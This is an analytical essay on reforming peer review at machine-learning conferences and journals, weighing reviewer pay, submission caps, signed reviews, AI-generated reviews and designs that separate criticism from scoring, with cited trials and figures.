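The best evidence on pay comes from two journals outside computer science. Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, tested offering reviewers $250 at *Critical Care Medicine* between September 2023 and March 2024. The journal alternated two-week periods with and without the offer and sent 715 invitations.

| *Critical Care Medicine* | No payment | $250 offer |
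|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 48% | 53% |
| Completed a review | 42% | 50% |
| Median time to complete | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality, as rated by editors (0 to 100) | 75 | 75 |

In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), paying reviewers produced a few more reviews, slightly faster. Chance probably doesn't explain the increase in completed reviews, but it could explain the difference in how many invitations reviewers accepted. Editors' ratings showed no improvement in quality, but they covered only 205 of the 333 reports, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The journal paid for 206 reviews to get about 31 more than it would otherwise have had, or roughly $1,600 per extra review.

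*Biology Open* got much larger effects with a different design. *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes the first pilot, run in late 2024 with 20 manuscripts and 80 reviewers. The reviewers agreed in advance to respond quickly, for either £220 per paper or a retainer of £600 a quarter. The journal extended the scheme in April 2025, paying £220 only if the review arrived on time and met the editors' standards. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that the average time to a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5. Reviewers accepted 67% of invitations, compared with 23% under the usual system, and editors gave fewer reviews low marks for usefulness. Manuscript acceptance rates barely differed, at 59% and 61%.

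Nobody assigned papers to the two systems at random, and the paid reviewers had signed up for fast work, so the results can't all be credited to payment. Still, making payment depend on quality is the right design according to the inequality, because the reviewer is rewarded only if the editor is satisfied. The design works only as well as the editor can judge reviews, and former editors in King and Worthington's comparison preferred model-written reviews to those of paid experts. The commentator Downes (2026) expects quality to decline as people get used to the money and speed up to earn more. Six months or a year of data can't rule that out, and a model would make speeding up very easy.

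Conferences would struggle to pay for reviews. At $250 each, the reviews for ICML's 2026 main track would have cost about $23 million, or about $950 per submission.

### Limiting and charging for submissions

Caps and fees reduce the number of papers but don't give reviewers a direct reason to read more carefully. They can help indirectly, since a reviewer with two papers can spend more time on each than a reviewer with six.

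ICLR's cap of 20 papers per author, introduced for 2027, will do little to bring back careful reading. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before. Xing and Brian counted 101 such authors, who together exceeded the limit by 721 authorships. Even if each of those had been on a different paper, the cap would have affected under 4% of submissions, and many of those papers would probably still have been submitted without the extra name. Zhong points out that one person appeared on 42 submissions to ICLR 2025, but nobody was first author of more than seven.

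ICLR also allows authors only one paper with no co-author qualified to review. The rule responds to the roughly 20% of 2026 submissions that had no author on the reviewing committee. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. But adding one qualified co-author raises a team's limit from one paper to 20, and ICLR admits that this encourages "gift authorships", in which someone lends their name to work they didn't do. Such a co-author has to write at most six reviews and seems unlikely to write them carefully. Xing and Brian would let any team submit up to 20 papers, and a qualified co-author would add to the team's reviewing duty instead of raising its limit.

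IJCAI-ECAI, another AI conference, charged $100 in 2026 for each paper after an author's first. Economists have more experience with fees. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 economics journals charged one, including 68% of the top 50 but 2% of the bottom 50. Authors can send a rejected paper to a lower-ranked journal, where it needs new reviewers, so a fee at one journal reduces the total reviewing work only if authors give up, try fewer journals, or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports. Fees can also shut out authors without funding, which is why Zhong prefers a deposit that people can earn by reviewing.

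### Publishing and signing reviews

A careless review is more likely to embarrass its writer if it is published under the writer's name. Publishing reviews anonymously doesn't seem to be enough. ICLR already does this, and many of its reviews still appear to be generated by language models.

Requiring reviewers to sign their reviews would add a penalty for careless ones, but it would also expose reviewers to pressure. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers froze the discussion, restored the earlier scores and gave every paper a new area chair.

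The leak is a poor test of signed reviews, since the reviewers hadn't agreed to be named and the decisions were still open. If a venue published names only after its decisions, nobody could bully a reviewer into changing a score. A junior researcher might still hesitate to criticise someone who could later sit on a hiring committee. Wang and colleagues link fear of retaliation to vague, borderline reviews. Reviewers could sign voluntarily, which would let careful ones take credit, but careless ones would stay anonymous.

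Publishing more reviews, even unsigned ones, may also increase hidden model use, because reviewers who fear being identified by their style have a reason to let a model rewrite their text.

### Showing how a reviewer reached a judgement

Another approach is to make reviewers account for their reasoning. One 2026 proposal would have them declare their use of models on a five-level scale, from correcting grammar (level one) to delegating the judgement itself (level five). From level four, where the model suggests possible flaws and the reviewer checks them, reviewers would also keep a record that someone else could inspect. Honest reviewers would know what to disclose, and an area chair could treat a level-four criticism with suitable caution. But a declaration alone barely changes the inequality. ICLR's 2026 disclosure rule didn't stop reviewers from submitting generated reviews. Someone who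 delegates the judgement can declare level one and have a model write a plausible account of how they arrived at each point, while honest reviewers have more paperwork.

Faking an answer is harder in conversation. An area chair could pick reviews at random and spend 15 minutes asking each reviewer to explain the main objection and where in the paper it comes from. At ICML's size, checking one review in ten would take about 2,300 hours, or 1.3 hours for each of the 1,728 area chairs. A reviewer with five papers would have a 41% chance of at least one conversation (1 − 0.9⁵). Some reviewers would prepare by asking a model for a briefing, but they would still have to understand the criticism they had submitted.

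Regular checks also reduce the need for severe penalties. In the earlier example, diligence is worth two hours and a generated review is 90% as convincing. Suppose careful reading also takes two hours. With a 2% chance of detection, the penalty has to be worth about 88 hours of the reviewer's time to deter generated reviews. With a 10% chance, 16 hours is enough, which a venue might impose by withholding the reviews of the reviewer's own papers or deducting points. These figures assume that the conversation exposes every generated review it covers, so the real penalty would have to be somewhat larger.

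Incentives also need to be stronger when more reviewers have already stopped reading carefully. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a field in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and shortcuts. Each side's bad habit makes the other's more rewarding. In an illustrative example where 80% of each group had the bad habit, a temporary reward for careful reviewing had to last at least 43 units of the model's time, or the field returned to its old habits. These units don't correspond to months or years, but a one-year pilot could fail because it was too short, even if the same reform would have worked over five years. Weaker support could be enough to protect a field where most reviewers still read carefully.

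## Should the power to decide be separated from the work of criticism?

One way to protect decisions from bad reviews is to make reviewers more careful, and another is to limit how much a bad review can affect the decision. On a conference review form, the same person lists a paper's weaknesses and turns them into a score. Language models strengthen the case for splitting these tasks, because they are much better at finding problems than at judging which ones justify rejection.

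Journals already separate deciding from criticism to some extent. In the newsletter Ctrl. Alt. Tim, a journal editor describes recommending minor revisions when two reviewers wanted to reject, and rejecting a paper that had several positive reviews. An editor who reads submissions closely can discount a bad review. An ICML area chair, with about 14 papers and more than 50 reviews to handle, has much less time to do so.

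### Four limits on a reviewer's power

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can verify a verdict on novelty or significance when the decision is due. Better training, more reviewers and better models may all help, but they can't remove that uncertainty. The proposal is therefore to limit "evaluative authority", the power of a score, objection or recommendation to affect the final decision. It has four principles:

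1. Whoever writes the criticism does not alone turn it into a score or recommendation.
2. Someone independent checks each important judgement before it can affect the decision. They ask whether the evidence supports it, whether the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough for the weight it would carry.
3. Authors can challenge a judgement, and a successful challenge can narrow it, change the score or remove it from the reasons for the decision.
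4. If a judgement influenced a decision and later turns out to be poorly supported, the record shows both the judgement and its correction.

The main difference from ordinary reviewing is that the check comes earlier. Authors can already reply to a review, but by then the area chair may have seen a low score and begun to doubt the paper. The question about weight is probably the most useful of the three, and the hardest to answer. A criticism such as "the paper omits a baseline" can be true without being a reason to reject.

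Parts of this already exist. At TMLR, a machine-learning journal, anonymous reviews become public once all of them are in, and the authors' replies appear immediately. Reviewers have to keep discussing the issues they raised until both sides have explored them sufficiently. This gives authors a right to answer and leaves a record, although readers must work out which criticisms survived. The discussion also takes time that reviewers may not have. Hullman reports that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives 500 every 19 days.

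A model could do some of the checking. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes a system that revises a model's review against the evidence in the paper. The reviews became shorter and better supported without losing important issues. But a model may judge its own work poorly. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.1 check a review it had written, it found no faults and gave the paper an 8 out of 10, but it found faults in all four human reviews of the same paper. One paper is weak evidence, but it is a reason to have someone else do the check.

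### One negative review, step by step

That paper was a submission that ICLR had rejected in 2025. Its four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 6 is just above the acceptance threshold. The reviewer who gave the 3 was fairly confident, at 4 out of 5. The proposed process would handle that review as follows:

1. The reviewer submits criticisms without a score.
2. A model reads the criticisms and gives the score that fits them best. ChatGPT 5.1 gave a 6.
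3. The model compares the criticisms with the paper. It labelled these superficial, inaccurate and misguided, the last meaning that the reviewer had misread the paper or objected to something irrelevant.
4. The authors can challenge the review. The trial skipped this step because the original authors took no part.
5. The area chair weighs the review, the model's score and the labels. If they conflict, the chair can consult the paper, ask for clarification, give the review less weight, or refuse to let it settle the outcome alone.
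6. If the review influences the decision and later proves unfounded, the correction goes on the record. The trial did not test this step either.

Meanwhile, the model wrote its own criticisms of the paper, also without a score. Four researchers read them and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. An experienced area chair then considered everything and recommended rejection, which matched ICLR's decision.

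The model's scores for the four human reviews were 6, 8, 6 and 8. It raised two scores and lowered none, which brought the average from 5.75 to 7. Models are often lenient, so the gap between the reviewer's 3 and the model's 6 may partly reflect the model's generosity, and it doesn't establish that the process caught an unfair reviewer. The model also found fault with all four reviews, including the one that had given the paper an 8, so its labels did little to help the area chair decide which reviews to distrust.

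A reviewer who wants a paper rejected and knows that a model will infer the score could also adapt by writing harsher criticisms. They would still have to state their reasons, which other people could challenge. That seems better than an unexplained score of 3, but some of the reviewer's power would shift from the score to the wording of the review.

Wang and colleagues also calculate the reviewer time required. In the table, F is the time for a full review and S is the time to check someone else's review. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a full review takes four hours and a check takes one.

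| Arrangement for one paper | Human reviewing time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviews | 4F | 16 hours |
| Four human reviews, and a person checks each | 4F + 4S | 20 hours |
| Two human reviews that a model checks, and one AI review that two people check | 2F + 2S | 10 hours |

At ICML's scale, a human check of every review would take about 91,000 extra hours. A field short of reviewers is unlikely to find that time, so in practice the proposal depends on models. The version that needs the least reviewer time still produces four judgements per paper, but only two come from people who had to read it. All four researchers who checked the AI review found checking it easier than ordinary reviewing, and two of them never opened the paper.

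The area chair in the trial found the job neither easier nor harder, but handled only one paper. If every review at ICML came with a disputed score that took ten minutes to resolve, each area chair would have about nine more hours of work. Wang and colleagues suggest that a venue with limited resources should first check clear recommendations to accept or reject, since mistakes in these do the most damage.

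### Other ways to divide the work

Several other designs separate criticism from selection. They differ mainly in who sees a model's criticism and when.

| Design | Who criticises | What selects the papers | How a model could still influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI review without a score | People and a model | Area chair or editor | Reviewers and chairs adopt its points |
| AI feedback before submission | A model, then people | Area chair or editor | Authors write for the model's taste |
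| Two gates | Models check the evidence | People judge a short brief, and the evidence must also pass | A false alarm blocks a paper |
| Publish first, evaluate later | Reviewers, in public | An editor, before any review | Generated reviews stay beside the paper |
| Lottery | Whoever checks soundness | Chance, among papers that pass | A false alarm keeps a paper out of the draw |

Leaving the score out of an official AI review, as AAAI did, prevents organisers from averaging it with the human scores, but the review can still be powerful. Li is much less worried about AI reviews as optional second opinions than about journals where authors must answer every point. If a journal demands a reply to each of a model's 30 objections, the review shapes the authors' next month of work even without a score.

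Google's Paper Assistant Tool separates criticism from the decision more cleanly, by giving the model's feedback only to authors, before they submit. Researchers seem to prefer this. Lemberger and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who had compared AI reviews with human ones and found that they overwhelmingly wanted AI as a check before submission, not as a replacement for reviewers.

*Ignore the Writing* requires a paper to pass both human judgement of its short brief and a check of the full record by models. Kostakos, the author, answers the objection that people would just reward an exciting pitch by pointing out that a brief with unsupported claims would fail verification. This design gives a model more authority than the others do, since it could block a paper by itself. That may be acceptable when the problem is a statistic that nobody can reproduce, but authors would need a person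 to appeal to when the model is wrong.

Since 2023, the journal *eLife* has made no accept-or-reject decision after review. It publishes every paper that its editors send out for review, along with the reviews and a short assessment of how important the findings are and how strong the evidence is. A mistake shared by several reviewers can therefore damage a paper's reputation but can't stop its publication. Selection now happens when editors choose what to review, before anyone has examined the paper closely. Readers can also treat the assessment as a new grade. The company that calculates impact factors stopped giving *eLife* one because publication there no longer depended on the reviewers' verdict. Losing the impact factor is a serious disadvantage for authors whose employers count it.

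Publishing papers before review doesn't keep out generated reviews. PREreview is a platform where volunteers review preprints, which are papers posted before any journal accepts them. In *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, Sansing (2026) reports reviews that seem to come from a model without disclosure, and people who disclose their use of AI but post many reviews in quick succession. PREreview expects people to author all its reviews and wants readers to know when a model helped, without punishing reviewers. That is easier for a platform that doesn't accept or reject papers.

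A lottery would separate decisions from criticism most fully, because no judgement of importance affects the outcome. Some research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy, already draw lots among grant applications that reviewers consider good enough or can't rank against each other. If half of ICML's submissions passed a soundness check, a draw for the same number of places would give each about a 53% chance of acceptance.

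In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee accepted 51% of the papers that the first had accepted, but only 18% of those that the first had rejected. Reviewers' judgments were therefore noisy but still informative, and a lottery among all sound papers would discard that information. A lottery limited to borderline papers would lose much less of it. Lotteries would also encourage researchers to submit more papers, because a sound but dull paper that might now have a 10% chance of acceptance would have a much better one. A venue that adopted a lottery would have to limit submissions at the same time.

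### What should journals change if AI reviews are better?

King and Worthington found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts, and they discuss how journals might respond. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues, in Turner's summary, that a fair test compares the model with the typical reviewer, who is tired and unpaid. Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it sooner.

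King and Worthington sketch one option in which a journal publishes an official reviewing prompt. Authors run it on their own paper, revise as often as they like, and submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they still disagree. The editor reads these alongside a second AI review, generated with a private prompt. The editor then makes the decision, calling in human reviewers for hard cases. Authors could fix most problems before taking up anyone else's time, and reviewers would be free for the papers that need them.

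This option has two weaknesses. First, authors can test their papers against a public prompt before submitting, and keeping the prompt private is only a partial safeguard, because several models give higher ratings to papers with confident wording or authors from famous universities. Second, if both AI reviews miss a paper's central flaw, the paper looks easy and no human reviewer sees it. A journal could reduce this risk by also sending people a random sample of the papers that look easy, which would show how often the models miss something important.

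Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that the comparison used model-generated criteria to judge the reviews and that the editors may have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects. But Erz accepts that models review papers very well, and has used them for years to find remaining problems before showing a draft to colleagues. The dispute is about what should follow from that ability.

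Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews at all. A system would first have to preserve the diversity of reviewers' views and resist gaming, and their tests suggest that current models do neither. Meeting both conditions would not automatically make a system fit for the job, because a field would still have to decide who is accountable and how much oversight it wants. Reviewers help decide where a field goes next, and Baumann and colleagues call handing that role to AI systems a risky transfer of power. They also argue that the prospect of better models is no reason to deploy systems that fail now.

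They accept tested AI assistance in reviewing, especially where people can quickly verify the output, such as a list of references that don't exist. Before a venue deploys a tool, they ask for tests against manipulation, an acceptable false-alarm rate, and publication of the prompt, the model version and how the venue uses them. They cite false-alarm rates as high as 35% for tools that look for errors, which they consider too high for influencing reviewers but possibly acceptable for authors checking their own work.

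Separating criticism from scoring would address part of this case. Rewriting a paper to raise a model's score achieves little if the model gives no score, though an author could still rewrite it to attract fewer objections. The lack of diversity remains, because models that raise the same points will do so whether or not they also give a score. Keeping the prompt private, as in King and Worthington's option, would also break the rule on publication unless the journal released the prompt later.

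Despite their titles, both sides think AI feedback can be useful to authors before submission. They disagree about what AI may do after a paper is submitted. Reviewers are also divided. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews, while a small majority of the ICML 2026 respondents supported a pilot.

Other people would keep a human editor in charge and let models help. Turner thinks an accountable person has to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal. Munger, in *Peer Review 2027*, wants people to evaluate papers and models to do concrete tasks such as rerunning an analysis, partly because the system has to withstand authors who game it. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou, who worked on the ICLR 2025 feedback experiment, also concludes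 that judgement calls still need people, though models are good at spotting gaps.

Records from *Organization Science* give this view some support. The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that human reviews there correlated with editors' decisions, while reviews with a lot of model-written text did not, even though the editors read both kinds. But the same finding would appear if editors overlooked useful points in dull prose. Leaving the decision to one editor also makes it depend more on that person's taste.

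### Does the separation survive when people read the AI review first?

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgement one meets, is a problem for every design in which people see a model's criticism before deciding. A reviewer who reads a list of ten weaknesses before opening the paper may look for those and miss others. The model would then influence the verdict even though a person makes the decision.

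The trial on the ICLR paper is weak evidence for this. The four researchers who worked from the same AI review gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 2.1 for the four original reviewers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detailed list of strengths and weaknesses pulled everyone's scores towards the borderline. The two researchers who consulted the paper both gave it a 5, so looking at it did not spread the scores out. But the trial had only four people and one paper, and no comparison group scored the paper without the AI review, so those four might have agreed more than most reviewers do anyway.

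Evidence from larger trials is indirect. Baumann and colleagues cite research showing that seeing a model's output changed what people produced in other tasks, such as labelling data. Few reviewers and chairs in the AAAI survey said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but people often don't notice what has influenced them. Li points out that no study has tested AI reviews in a realistic review cycle, where authors must answer them and editors must act on the answers.

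Organisers can keep AI reviews from influencing decisions by introducing them later in the process. At EMNLP 2026, authors see the AI reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, and then rate the AI reviews for accuracy and relevance. The AI reviews play no part in the decision, so a serious error that only the model found cannot affect it.

A compromise would be to make reviewers submit their own assessment before they see the AI review, and to keep both versions if they change their minds. If a reviewer lowered a score after reading a particular objection, the area chair could see that and check the objection. ICLR already collects an unaided assessment from reviewers who use a model, so the extra work would be small. This wouldn't help if a reviewer had privately asked a similar model first.

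*Fighting Fire with Fire* suggests a randomised trial in which some reviewers don't see the AI review, and this trial could also measure anchoring. Judging by the precision of ICML's comparison on 940 papers, about 1,000 papers should usually be enough to detect a 0.1-point shift in scores. Researchers should also compare how widely the scores vary and how many of the model's points the reviewers repeat.

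Agreement with the AI review isn't always harmful, because its criticisms may be right. To test whether reviewers are learning from the AI review or just anchoring on it, researchers could add one false criticism to the AI reviews of papers whose authors have agreed, and count how many reviewers repeat it. They would have to run this outside the real decision process, so that the false criticism couldn't hurt a paper's chance of acceptance.

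The tools that area chairs use also need testing. Some chairs at ICML had a model summarise the reviews. Even if a conference removed every score from its AI reviews, such a summary could still determine which objections the chair reads first.
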